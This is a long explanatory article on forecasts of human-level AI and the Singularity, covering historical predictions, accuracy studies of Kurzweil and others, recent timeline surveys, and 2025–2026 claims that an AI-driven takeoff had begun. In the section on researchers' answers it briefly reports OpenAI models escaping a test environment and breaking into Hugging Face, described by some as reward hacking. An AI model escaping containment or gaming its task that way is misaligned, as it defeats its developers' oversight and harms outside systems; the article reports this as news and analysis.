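| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | Due | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | After five minutes, an average interrogator has no more than a 70% chance of identifying the computer | about 2000 | Missed; programs reached this standard in the 2020s |
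| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer is world chess champion | 1967 | Missed; a computer beat the champion in 1997 |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer discovers and proves an important new theorem | 1967 | Missed by decades |
| Simon and Newell | 1957 | A computer writes music that critics accept as having considerable aesthetic value | 1967 | True if a few critics are enough, missed if most have to agree |
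| Simon and Newell | 1957 | Most theories in psychology take the form of programs, or of statements about them | 1967 | Missed if "most" means a majority, though such theories became common |
| Good | 1958 | A really useful artificial brain | 1972–1989 | Missed |
| Von Foerster and colleagues | 1960 | World population becomes infinite | 13 November 2026, give or take 5.5 years | Missed; about 8.3 billion people |
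| Good | 1962 | Machines surpass people and science advances explosively | 1978 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine, more probably than not | 2000 | Did not happen, which a forecast of just over 50% allows for |
| Simon | 1965 | Machines can do any work a man can do | 1985 | Missed |
| Minsky | 1967 | Researchers have substantially solved the problem of creating AI | 1990s | Missed |
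| Moravec | 1976 | $1 million buys the computing power of a brain | 1986 | Missed by more than ten years, even on his low estimate for the brain |
| Solomonoff | 1985 | Machines can improve themselves | 1991–2045 | Open |
| Vinge | 1993 | People have the means to create superhuman intelligence | 2023, or 2030 at the outside | 2023: missed if the test is a superhuman machine, arguable if it is only the means to build one. 2030: open |
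| Moravec | 1998 | $1,000 buys 100 trillion instructions a second | before 2030 | Met for the simple arithmetic of neural networks, open for general-purpose instructions |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI | 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 1999 | Computers reach human-level intelligence | 2029 | Open |
| Kurzweil | 2001 | $1,000 buys 2 × 10^16 calculations a second | 2023 | Missed; it bought less than a tenth of that |
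| Kurzweil | 2005 | Intelligence expands a billionfold | 2045 | Open |

None of the forecasts of general machine intelligence that fell due by 2000 came true. Some of the narrower ones came true decades late.

All the missed dates for general machine intelligence were too early, but a forecast cannot be shown to be too late until such a machine exists. A 1965 prediction that it would arrive in 2200, for example, may also be badly wrong.

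The failed forecasts show that the forecasters' methods were unreliable, but not that the event is far off. Whether human-level machines arrive in 2030 or 2130, 1978, 1985 and 2000 would have passed without them, so the failures favour neither date. Unreliable methods are a reason for low confidence in any single date, including a distant one. Anyone who concluded in 1990 from Simon and Newell's failed forecast that a computer chess champion was generations away would have been wrong within seven years.

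### Is it always twenty years away?

Sceptics often say that human-level AI is always twenty years away. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, tested this on 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, which Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter of the Singularity Institute had found by searching the literature. Of these, 95 gave a date for AI with roughly human abilities. Stuart Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. If the forecaster gave a range, he used the midpoint, and if the forecaster gave probabilities, he used the year by which they thought such AI was 50% likely.

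The predictions clustered modestly, with 34 of the 95 (36%) placing AI 16 to 25 years ahead. Gaps of fifty years between predictions were common. Fifteen of the predictions had already failed, and the number of years they had allowed followed much the same pattern.

The paper's best-known finding, that experts did no better than anyone else, rested on a mistaken comparison. It reported that 21 of 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of 33 others (39%) fell in the 16-to-25-year range, and that the two distributions were almost identical. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public data did not record who was an expert. Armstrong and Sotala had used a column that recorded how each prediction was made, where "expert authority" meant that a prediction rested on an expert's unexplained judgement. Good, Moravec and Kurzweil each appeared in both groups, because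 they had sometimes given reasons and sometimes not. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction.

Armstrong then recounted the predictions by the forecaster's occupation.

| Group | 10–25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

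People who work on AGI were the most optimistic group, although Armstrong warned that the data were very sparse. Their optimism could mean that they know more about AGI or that only optimists choose the work. The recount does not show which explanation is correct or which group is right.

Public predictions also come only from people who want to make them. In the early 1970s the British AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed about ten times as many computer scientists as there were people known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most of those surveyed thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014, and they were right. Armstrong and Sotala seem to have counted the whole survey as one prediction.

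Asking the same question repeatedly is a better test of the twenty-year claim. Katja Grace has led four surveys of AI researchers, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, the last of which was published in September 2026. She answers common criticisms of their methods in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, gives the year by which researchers in each survey saw a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people.

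| Survey | Year with a 50% chance | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The wait in the last column fell from 45 years to 18 in eight years, much faster than the passage of time alone would explain. If researchers had kept predicting AI in twenty years, the figure would have stayed near 20. They may have overreacted to ChatGPT, since the largest change came between 2022 and 2023. Coefficient Giving, a grant-making organization, reproduces an older chart by Grace in which predictions and surveys cluster around 2040 to 2050, a range that gets nearer every year instead of staying twenty years ahead.

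Another common suspicion is that forecasters choose a date just before their own deaths, so that the machines will arrive in time to save them. Kevin Kelly named this the Maes–Garreau law in 2007. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about 17% would have fallen that close.

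The result counts against Kelly's law but not against the looser claim that people date the event within their lifetimes. A 40-year-old who predicts AI in twenty years expects to live to see it, yet the test counts that prediction as evidence against the law. Forecasters' ages at their predicted dates vary. Good was 61 in 1978, and Kurzweil will be 97 in 2045. Vinge's thirty-year forecast expired in 2023, a year before he died.

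Armstrong and Sotala also explained why we should expect experts to be bad at predicting when such a machine will arrive. People learn to judge well when they quickly find out whether they were right, and nobody gets that feedback about a machine that does not exist. Many forecasters who relied on hardware trends also failed to show that better hardware would be enough without new insights.

*The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014) examined several cases in detail and found that experts were generally overconfident and that models did better than expert judgement. There was overconfidence among both optimists and sceptics. In a talk on the earlier study, Armstrong contrasted the researchers at Dartmouth in 1956, who hoped for something close to general intelligence after a few months' work, with Dreyfus, who claimed nine years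 later that AI had nearly reached its limit.

### Scoring Kurzweil

Kurzweil made so many dated predictions that people have been able to grade them. *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described the world of 2009 and 2019, mostly through gadgets and their uses. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), Kurzweil reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 127, or 86%, as correct.

In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) asked volunteers to grade the same chapter, which he divided into 172 predictions. They used a five-point scale from true to false, with "cannot decide" in the middle. Nine people volunteered directly to him, and a separate group worked through the website Youtopia. In 2020 he repeated the exercise with 105 predictions for 2019 and 34 volunteers. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* lists the results, combined here into three grades.

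| Predictions for | Judges | True or weakly true | Cannot decide | False or weakly false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Nine volunteers | 42% | 12% | 46% |
| 2009 | Youtopia group | 30% | 13% | 57% |
| 2019 | 34 volunteers | 24% | 10% | 67% |

Much of the difference between 86% and 30% comes from vague wording. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism* cites a 2005 talk in which he said that "by 2010 computers will disappear" because they would be small enough to embed in clothing and surroundings. By 2010 many kinds of objects contained tiny processors, so he could call this correct, but people still used laptops, so others could call it false. He also used ordinary words in unusual senses. One of the volunteers' readers thought that he called anything "common" if people could buy it, even if few had.

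The score also depends on how the judge divides the text. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use in 2009, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be conventional. One assessor marked the first half false and the second half true. That scores 50% if the halves count as two predictions, but 0% if they count as one that must be right in every part. A reader who applied this stricter rule put Kurzweil's accuracy at 10–20%, compared with half in Armstrong's own first sample.

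The judges had different biases too. Kurzweil stood to gain from a high score, and he may have thought new technologies were more widespread than they were. Volunteers may not have known about some products that existed.

None of these percentages accounts for how hard the predictions were. The prediction for 2019 that the volunteers rated most accurate, that there would still be a human underclass, required little insight into technology. Kurzweil's 1999 forecast that people would use nearly unbreakable encryption and still worry about privacy was more impressive. As a rough comparison, Luu, in *futurist predictions*, gave the physicist Michio Kaku an accuracy of 3% and found the trend-watcher John Naisbitt's predictions too vague to score. Armstrong thought that even 30% was much better than chance for predictions as specific as many of Kurzweil's, and that Kurzweil's real weakness was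 in judging his own predictions.

The volunteers all agreed that five of the 2019 predictions were false. These concerned convincing virtual reality, such as phone calls with three-dimensional images and an artificial sense of touch. Kurzweil's defenders suggest that he is right about what will happen but expects it too early, and that many of his predictions for 2009 had come true by 2019. This would make his dates less reliable without refuting his account of the direction of change. Their claim is also hard to test, because almost any prediction of a new product looks better given enough time. Two of the 2019 predictions, that most teaching and most meetings would take place remotely, came true temporarily in 2020, but they do not support his theory because the pandemic was the cause.

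The accuracy of Kurzweil's predictions fell from 30–42% at ten years to 24% at twenty. Different judges assessed different predictions, so the comparison is rough, but one would expect more errors in predictions that look further ahead. His 2045 date for the Singularity was forty years away when he published it.

### The dates people give now

Current forecasts range from 2027 to the end of the century, and much of the spread comes from differences in the questions. In the latest of Grace's surveys, researchers asked when machines could do every task gave 2042, while those asked when every occupation could be fully automated gave 2098. A machine that can do every task can do every job, so the second date should be no later than the first. Grace's team could not fully explain the 56-year gap, according to Portfolio.

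The survey went to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023, and it received 1,580 usable answers, which date from December 2024. It probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports a panel survey from April and May 2026. Superforecasters are people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions. The panel defined AGI as a commercial system that outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, and costs no more than five times as much as the person. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming this would happen, the median forecast was 2050,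 with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

People often quote the 2050 figure without its condition. Together, the two medians imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5), and a 50% chance some years later.

Metaculus, a public forecasting website, uses tests that a judge could apply to a single system. The AI Futures Project, a small research group, asks about the automation of AI research, which would come before that of everything else. The group gave its latest forecasts on 10 November in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026).

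| Forecasters | What has to happen | Central date |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | A company would rather keep only its AI researchers than only the best human ones | 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | One system passes a long Turing test, assembles a model car, and does well in exams and programming | October 2032 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
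| Superforecasters, spring 2026 | AGI as the panel defines it | 2047, if before 2100 |
| Experts, spring 2026 | AGI as the panel defines it | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2098 |

Different definitions explain only part of the disagreement between Lifland and colleagues and the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. The Institute's experts were asked about a similar capability and, assuming AGI arrives this century, put three-quarters of their probability after 2039.

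Some researchers think AGI, more loosely defined, already exists. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports a small October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the website Cybernews, which defined AGI as matching a well-educated person across a wide range of intellectual tasks. About 22% said it already existed and another 24% expected it within two years, but 52% said it would need a fundamental breakthrough.

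### Too slow and too fast

Early forecasters expected too much too soon, but most recent ones have underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared eighteen months of forecasts with the results and found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and what they promised within six months usually took six to eighteen months.

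In August 2025 Todd himself predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It had solved 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Yet Todd was more optimistic than most of the panel's other forecasters. He was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he guessed about halfway between the old trend and the new one.

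The researchers in Grace's 2024 survey missed by more. Their median date for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed to have solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, though mathematicians may need years to confirm it, and by October AI had reportedly solved hundreds of other open problems. AI also nearly reached the level forecast by the Forecasting Research Institute's panel while the survey was still open. The panel's median expert expected AI to complete 3.4-hour software tasks 80% of the time by the end of the year, and a new model reached 3.1 hours on 8 May.

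Forecasts about the economy had mixed results. By July, OpenAI and Anthropic together had passed $100 billion in annualized revenue, more than the $90 billion superforecasters had expected at the end of the year, but Todd's forecast of $225 billion may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on output and employment so far. Forecasters therefore look too cautious if progress is measured by test scores, but about right if it is measured by national statistics.

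The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, put the automation of AI research in 2027. By August 2026 its most optimistic member, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave even odds that this would happen before 2029, and Todd noted that events had moved at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. Then METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI was responsible for most of the increase. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario's schedule, and returned to a forecast of 2027. Three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had put the chance of such a large acceleration by November below 4%. They proposed several reasons for the model's error but could not settle on one.

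## Claims that the Singularity has begun, 2025–2026

Between June 2025 and October 2026, several heads of technology companies said that the Singularity had begun or was visibly approaching. They meant different things by the word, and most of them stood to gain if investors and customers agreed. AI companies also began to publish figures on how much of their research AI does, so outsiders can partly check the claim against the older definitions.

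### Altman's gentle version

On 10 June 2025, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay on his blog, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." He reported that scientists already said they were two or three times as productive with AI, and he expected AI to speed up AI research in particular. He called this "a larval version of recursive self-improvement", but added that it was not the same as a system rewriting its own code without help. He also described two slower loops, one in which income from AI pays for more data centres and another in which robots eventually build more robots.

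Vinge had compared the Singularity to a black hole because nobody could see what lay beyond it. Altman used the same image but also predicted what would follow. He wrote that in the 2030s people would still love their families and swim in lakes, while whole classes of jobs disappeared. He thought 2026 would probably bring systems that could reach new insights, and 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world.

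Altman also wrote that progress follows one smooth exponential curve, which always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. Modis and Hofstadter had already used that property to argue against Kurzweil's "knee of the curve". Altman's claim that the takeoff had begun therefore needs evidence other than the curve, and his essay relies mainly on scientists' reports of their own productivity.

That summer, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, similarly wrote that the company had "begun to see glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" (quoted in prinz, *The Gentle Singularity; The Fast Takeoff*, 2026).

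### The declarations of 2026

The table lists the main statements of 2026. Most appear in Shivam's *AI singularity explained* or Kahn's *Welcome to the singularity* (2026), two news articles that compare them.

| Date | Speaker | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| January | Elon Musk | "we have entered the singularity" |
| 29 April | Patrick Collison, Stripe | "day 119 of the singularity" |
| 20 May | Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind | humanity is "in the foothills of the singularity" |
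| 22 July | Elon Musk | "We are in the Singularity" |
| 25 July | Sam Altman | "We are now, like, in the singularity" |
| 19 August | The founders of Stripe | "as of January 1st, the world had entered the singularity" |
| October | Jack Clark, Anthropic | the Singularity began this year |

Musk did not define the Singularity in either statement. His July post replied to someone else's list of recent advances in AI. His company SpaceXAI competes with OpenAI and Anthropic, so he benefits if people believe the technology has reached a turning point.

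Hassabis made the most cautious statement. He called the progress of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, a dress rehearsal, which means that the Singularity itself is still to come. He was speaking after Google's annual developer conference, where the company promotes its new products.

Altman made his remark on the podcast *Relentless*. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026), he said that he and his colleagues used to discuss this moment at lunch "in a very not-serious way". The Indian Express adds that he could not name a single tipping point. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. In the same interview, Altman attacked the "terrifying" visions of unnamed rival companies and presented OpenAI as the company that would put AI in everyone's hands.

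Stripe, which processes online payments for businesses, made its announcement in a letter to investors. The letter called the term "singularity" "fuzzy and perhaps overworked". Stripe did not claim that a superhuman machine existed. The Blaze's *This company just bet billions on the singularity happening this year* (2026) explains that Stripe meant an economic turning point, after which businesses have to operate differently. *Stripe says "the singularity" has begun* (Primack and Lawler, 2026) reports that Stripe confirmed the same day that it was buying OpenRouter, a company that passes developers' requests to hundreds of AI models, for more than $8 billion. The letter also defended Stripe's decision to remain private. Both the purchase and the decision to remain private look wiser to an investor who believes that an extraordinary period has begun.

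In May, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2026) wrote in *Import AI 458* that people "might soon be able to build" a system able to develop its own successor. In October he went further and told the International Monetary Fund that the Singularity had begun. Kahn reports that Clark, drawing on Vinge, defined the Singularity as the moment when AI speeds up science to a pace that people struggle to follow. Vinge's 1993 essay set a stricter standard, since it treated superhuman intelligence as essential to the event.

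Anthropic also went public, filing its prospectus on 26 October and starting to trade on 19 November, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Eleven days later, Dario Amodei, its chief executive, wrote that AI could not yet build its own successor, though "it may be capable of it in the near future". Both founders can be right only under a definition like Clark's, which, unlike Good's, allows a Singularity to begin before machines design machines by themselves.

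### The researchers' answers

Altman's podcast appeared a few days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Business Insider asked several researchers whether the Singularity had begun, and Shivam reports their answers.

Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at Berkeley, did not think the Singularity had begun, and he doubted that Altman thought so either. Altman had recently said that AI might do a "significant fraction" of OpenAI's research by March 2028, which was almost two years away. His forecast implies that OpenAI had not yet handed its research to machines.

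Roman Yampolskiy, who studies AI safety at the University of Louisville, answered, "Rapid progress is not itself the singularity." Nick Bostrom was less definite, comparing the change to falling into a black hole, where a traveller may not notice crossing the horizon. But he saw only the "first stirrings" of recursive self-improvement, because current systems lack continual learning, the ability to keep learning from experience after training.

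The economist Ajay Agrawal objected that AI systems "do not want anything" and that their purposes come from the people who set their objectives. This is a reason to hold people responsible for what the systems do, but it does not refute the claim under Good's definition, because a machine could design a better machine when instructed to.

James Barrat, who had reported Good's late change of mind, was the only one of the five to agree with Altman. He thought the attack on Hugging Face showed that AI had already "slipped from our control". The attack was a serious failure of control, but programs have escaped their makers' control before. In 1988 the Morris worm, a student's experimental program with no intelligence, spread across the early internet and disabled thousands of computers.

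Two other experts denied that the attack showed independence. In Quiroz-Gutierrez's *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (2026), the technology analyst Brian Jackson pointed out that the models were still trying to complete a task people had given them, and that OpenAI was able to shut them down. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge called the behaviour reward hacking, in which a system finds an unintended way to raise its score.

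### Who does the research at AI companies

Good's definition is the hardest to meet. His ultraintelligent machine surpasses people in every intellectual activity, and the explosion starts when it designs its successors. No current system qualifies. In late November the commentator Zvi, in *AI #196*, credited AI with extraordinary mathematics but found it "remarkably bad" at writing. However, AI already helps people design better AI, which is an incomplete version of the process Good described.

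Anthropic has published the most figures. It says its model Claude writes more than 80% of the code that goes into its products. In one internal test, which Shivam describes, Claude Mythos Preview made a piece of training code run about 52 times as fast on average, compared with about 4 times for a skilled person. In an experiment on AI safety, a team of Claude agents closed 97% of the gap between a weak result and the best possible one, while two human researchers had closed 23% in about a week. People had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and Anthropic acknowledged that its models were still much worse at deciding which goals to pursue.

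OpenAI's figures are more modest. In September it announced an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined tasks under human direction. People still had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

The figures that companies report about themselves need checking. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an Anthropic report that relied partly on a staff survey, and judged that the survey provided little evidence. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown that people answer such questions inaccurately. Anthropic then let METR examine internal data and interview its researchers for eleven weeks.

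METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index and included three models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that scores on the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR also gave a wider range of 1.3 to 3 to allow for other uncertainties.

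METR then looked for the cause. Anthropic's computing power for training had grown no faster than before, so it could not explain the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR thought new staff, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but could not explain why it had lasted a year. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. On that estimate, progress would have been about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times.

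Anthropic's employees reported a much larger effect. Those who used its best internal model said that they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. The two figures can both be right if AI helps with only part of the work. Suppose that it makes a share s of the work 12 times as fast and leaves the rest alone. The whole then takes

(1 − s) + s/12

of the original time, which is one half when s = 0.55. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, makes a similar argument about code, where writing more of it helps little if some other part of the work is the bottleneck. His colleagues disagree about how strictly this applies. The employees may also have overestimated their own productivity, as METR had warned in May.

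METR's conclusion is the best outside evidence on the subject, but few people can check it because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the removal in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own.

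Anthropic's safety policy requires stronger precautions once AI doubles the pace of its progress, so that it makes two years' worth in one. In August the company did not think its models had reached this threshold, and in September it still had not found a sustained doubling. On 9 November it wrote that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. The next day it told American regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company as basing this on "what we expect from future models" and the overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. The company with the strongest published evidence therefore reported a doubling that was partly a forecast.

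### Is progress speeding up?

Under a definition based on accelerating change, the Singularity requires only a rising rate of progress, not a machine that works alone. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, around 90% faster than before. In September 2026 it estimated the rate since late 2024 at 14 points a year. Progress had therefore sped up once and then become steady, at least among publicly available models.

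Ramez Naam, a technology writer, used this steadiness in September to argue that no intelligence explosion was near. Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?*, on an economics blog, summarizes his four arguments:

- On OpenAI's data, AI can automate only short pieces of research.
- Research has diminishing returns, so each gain in AI's ability speeds it up by less.
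- Faster progress will therefore need exponentially more money and computing power.
- The rate of progress has not yet risen.

METR's report weakens the last argument, but only for one company. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and otherwise no change. The unreleased models make that interpretation much harder to defend. Naam's second and third arguments still stand. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas likewise found that each unit of progress had cost more than the last.

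The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel takes the opposite view. He thinks AI research resembles mathematics, where a program can check its answers and practise thousands of times, and where AI went from failing at simple sums to solving famous problems in about three years. He estimates that an automated researcher that thinks ten times as fast as a person and never stops would do about 50 times as much work in a week. But unlike mathematicians, who need little equipment, AI researchers have to wait for experiments to run. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration, but Anthropic removed its analysis of bottlenecks from the public report.

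In METR's result, the scores follow one straight line until October 2025 and then another that is about twice as steep. If each point on the index represents the same percentage gain, a straight line means exponential growth and a steeper one means faster exponential growth. Under hyperbolic growth, the line would keep bending upwards. One year of scores from a few models cannot show whether the line has bent once or is still bending, although METR thinks that AI's share of the speed-up has been growing.

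METR's other measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. It rose from about 4 minutes for Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 to roughly 12 hours by early 2026. That is a 180-fold increase in about 23 months, or a doubling about every three months. Between 2019 and 2025 it had doubled about every seven months. This is clear evidence of acceleration up to early 2026. METR considers its present tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours, and the newest models have reached that limit, so the measure cannot show what happened afterwards.

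Other signs of acceleration, such as shorter gaps between model releases, are easier to misread. According to the release dates Shivam cites, Claude Opus 4 came out 444 days after Claude 3 Opus. Anthropic's next leading model followed 186 days later, and the one after that 73 days later. Each gap was about 40% of the one before, similar to Solomonoff's series of ever shorter doublings. If the pattern had continued, Anthropic would have released infinitely many models within the next seven weeks. Instead, the gaps settled at around 60 days. They also depend on what companies choose to count as a new model.

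Revenue is a second example. Todd calculated in May, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that the combined revenue of the leading companies had grown 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. Anthropic had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI only three- or fourfold, so much of the rise in the combined growth rate came from Anthropic's increasing share of the total. If one company starts with revenue of 10 and grows fourfold a year, and another starts with 1 and grows tenfold, their total goes from 11 to 50, 260 and 1,640. The total's annual growth rises from 4.5-fold to 5.2-fold and then 6.3-fold, though each company's growth rate stays the same.

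### Have forecasters lost their grip?

If Vinge was right that progress after the Singularity would be harder to understand, forecasts should be getting worse, and some are. METR's staff had not expected a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who often publishes forecasts, had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. Stripe also told investors in its letter that the world was becoming harder to predict, according to The Free Press Journal's *Stripe Tells Investors The Singularity Began On January 1*.

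But these are ordinary errors. Greenblatt got the direction right and missed the size by less than a factor of two. Extending Epoch's index in a straight line from 2024 would have come close to the public scores of 2026, and most forecasts of output and employment were about right. Altman's prediction that systems would reach new insights in 2026 also came true. In July, Anthropic's model Fable 5 helped find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939.

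Mathematics comes closest to Vinge's description. In October OpenAI published 722 papers by an unreleased model on more than 370 open problems, and Kahn reports that mathematicians may need months or years to work through them. In *AI #196*, Zvi reports that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, the best-known open problem about prime numbers. The proof first ran to 17.4 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Claude later cut it to 76,000.

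A person reading a thousand lines a day would need about 48 years to finish the first version of the proof and two and a half months to finish the second. Lean can confirm that each step follows, so mathematicians can know that a theorem is true before anyone understands why. Until someone does, progress is "less understandable" in the sense Vinge meant in 1998. The shorter proof also shows that machines can make their results easier for people to follow. Most other fields have no such checker, and their research is still limited by how long experiments take and how quickly people can read the results.

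### Machines and all human minds together

By Kurzweil's measure, the world is far from the Singularity. He placed it at the point where the computing power added in a year reaches 10^35 calculations per second, a billion times his estimate for all human brains combined. In 2023, $1,000 bought less than 2 × 10^15 calculations per second. If that amount doubled every 16 months, $1,000 would buy less than 10^16 by the end of 2026, and a trillion dollars would buy less than 10^25. That is less than a tenth of his estimate for all human brains and less than a ten-billionth of the amount he set for the Singularity.

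Computing power is a poor measure of intelligence, so the comparison could mislead in either direction. In 2025 Altman said that ChatGPT was in some sense "already more powerful than any human who has ever lived" because hundreds of millions of people relied on it, but that is a measure of influence. Noahpinion comes closer to Kurzweil's comparison by describing AI as able to solve problems "too hard for all human mathematicians combined". However, mathematicians have never all worked together on one of these problems, so nobody knows what they could do, and the description covers only mathematics. The merger of people and machines, which Kurzweil considered part of the Singularity, has hardly started.

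### Stripe's economy and Quiggin's

Stripe's evidence comes from its own records. It told Kahn that from January 2026 the number of companies formed through Atlas, its service for setting up American corporations, more than doubled. New sign-ups rose by 50% in a year, the biggest increase in Stripe's history. The median new customer of 2026 earned 50% more than its 2025 counterpart had at the same stage.

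These are large changes, but Stripe's customers are not typical of the economy. Stripe says that 88% of the companies on Forbes's list of fifty leading AI businesses use its products, so an AI boom affects it earlier and more strongly than the wider economy. Stripe may also have taken customers from its competitors. A Nasdaq Economic Institute analysis of national census figures found 20% more one-person firms than in 2025, but almost no change in the formation of larger firms. A one-person firm may be a former employee doing the same work under a new name. Most executives in the 2026 survey described earlier had seen no effect of AI at their own firms.

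The Australian economist John Quiggin thinks this unevenness is normal. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) mostly reprints his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, because he found the same claims circulating again. In the review, he argued that people who work with computers mistake fast change in their own field for fast change in general. He could download shelves of books in minutes, but Kurzweil's book took six weeks to reach him from America, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for a steamship. He added that Americans were spending more time in their cars than a generation earlier, and that biotechnology had produced nothing to compare with penicillin or the contraceptive pill.

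The examples are twenty years old, and a new list would have to include mRNA vaccines and effective obesity drugs. His general point agrees with Robert Gordon's productivity figures. The October article's subtitle compares superhuman AI with fusion power as something always twenty years away. That comparison is weaker, since researchers' forecast dates for such AI have moved much closer in recent years.

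In November he restated the argument in terms of demand. People buy more computing as its price falls, and the elasticity of demand measures how much more. The next table shows what happens when the price halves.

| Elasticity of demand | Computing bought | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | up 41% | down 29% |
| 1 | doubles | unchanged |
| 1.5 | up 183% | up 41% |

In *The singularity and the knife-edge*, Quiggin (2026) writes that the figure has stayed close to 1 for decades, so computing has kept a roughly constant share of the economy while its price collapsed. If superintelligent agents push the figure well above 1, AI will grow until it takes over the economy. If they do not, AI will transform programming and mathematics but leave most other work unchanged, and investors will lose most of the money they have put into data centres. He finds the second outcome slightly more plausible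 but says nobody can be sure.

Noahpinion suggests how Stripe and Quiggin could be describing the same process. Once electricity and computer-controlled machines became worth adopting in an industry, they raised its productivity very quickly, and then the gains stopped. Such technologies produce many small jumps in productivity at different times, which national statistics average into gradual growth. Stripe could be seeing some of the first jumps.

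### What insiders do about it

People with a commercial interest in the claim have also acted as if it worried them. In July more than 1,100 researchers, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development if automated research began to compound too quickly. In September Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, published a paper on an intelligence explosion with Clark, Jakub Pachocki (OpenAI's chief scientist) and others. Senior people at two rival companies were now writing about a subject of which the AAAI panel had been generally sceptical in 2009.

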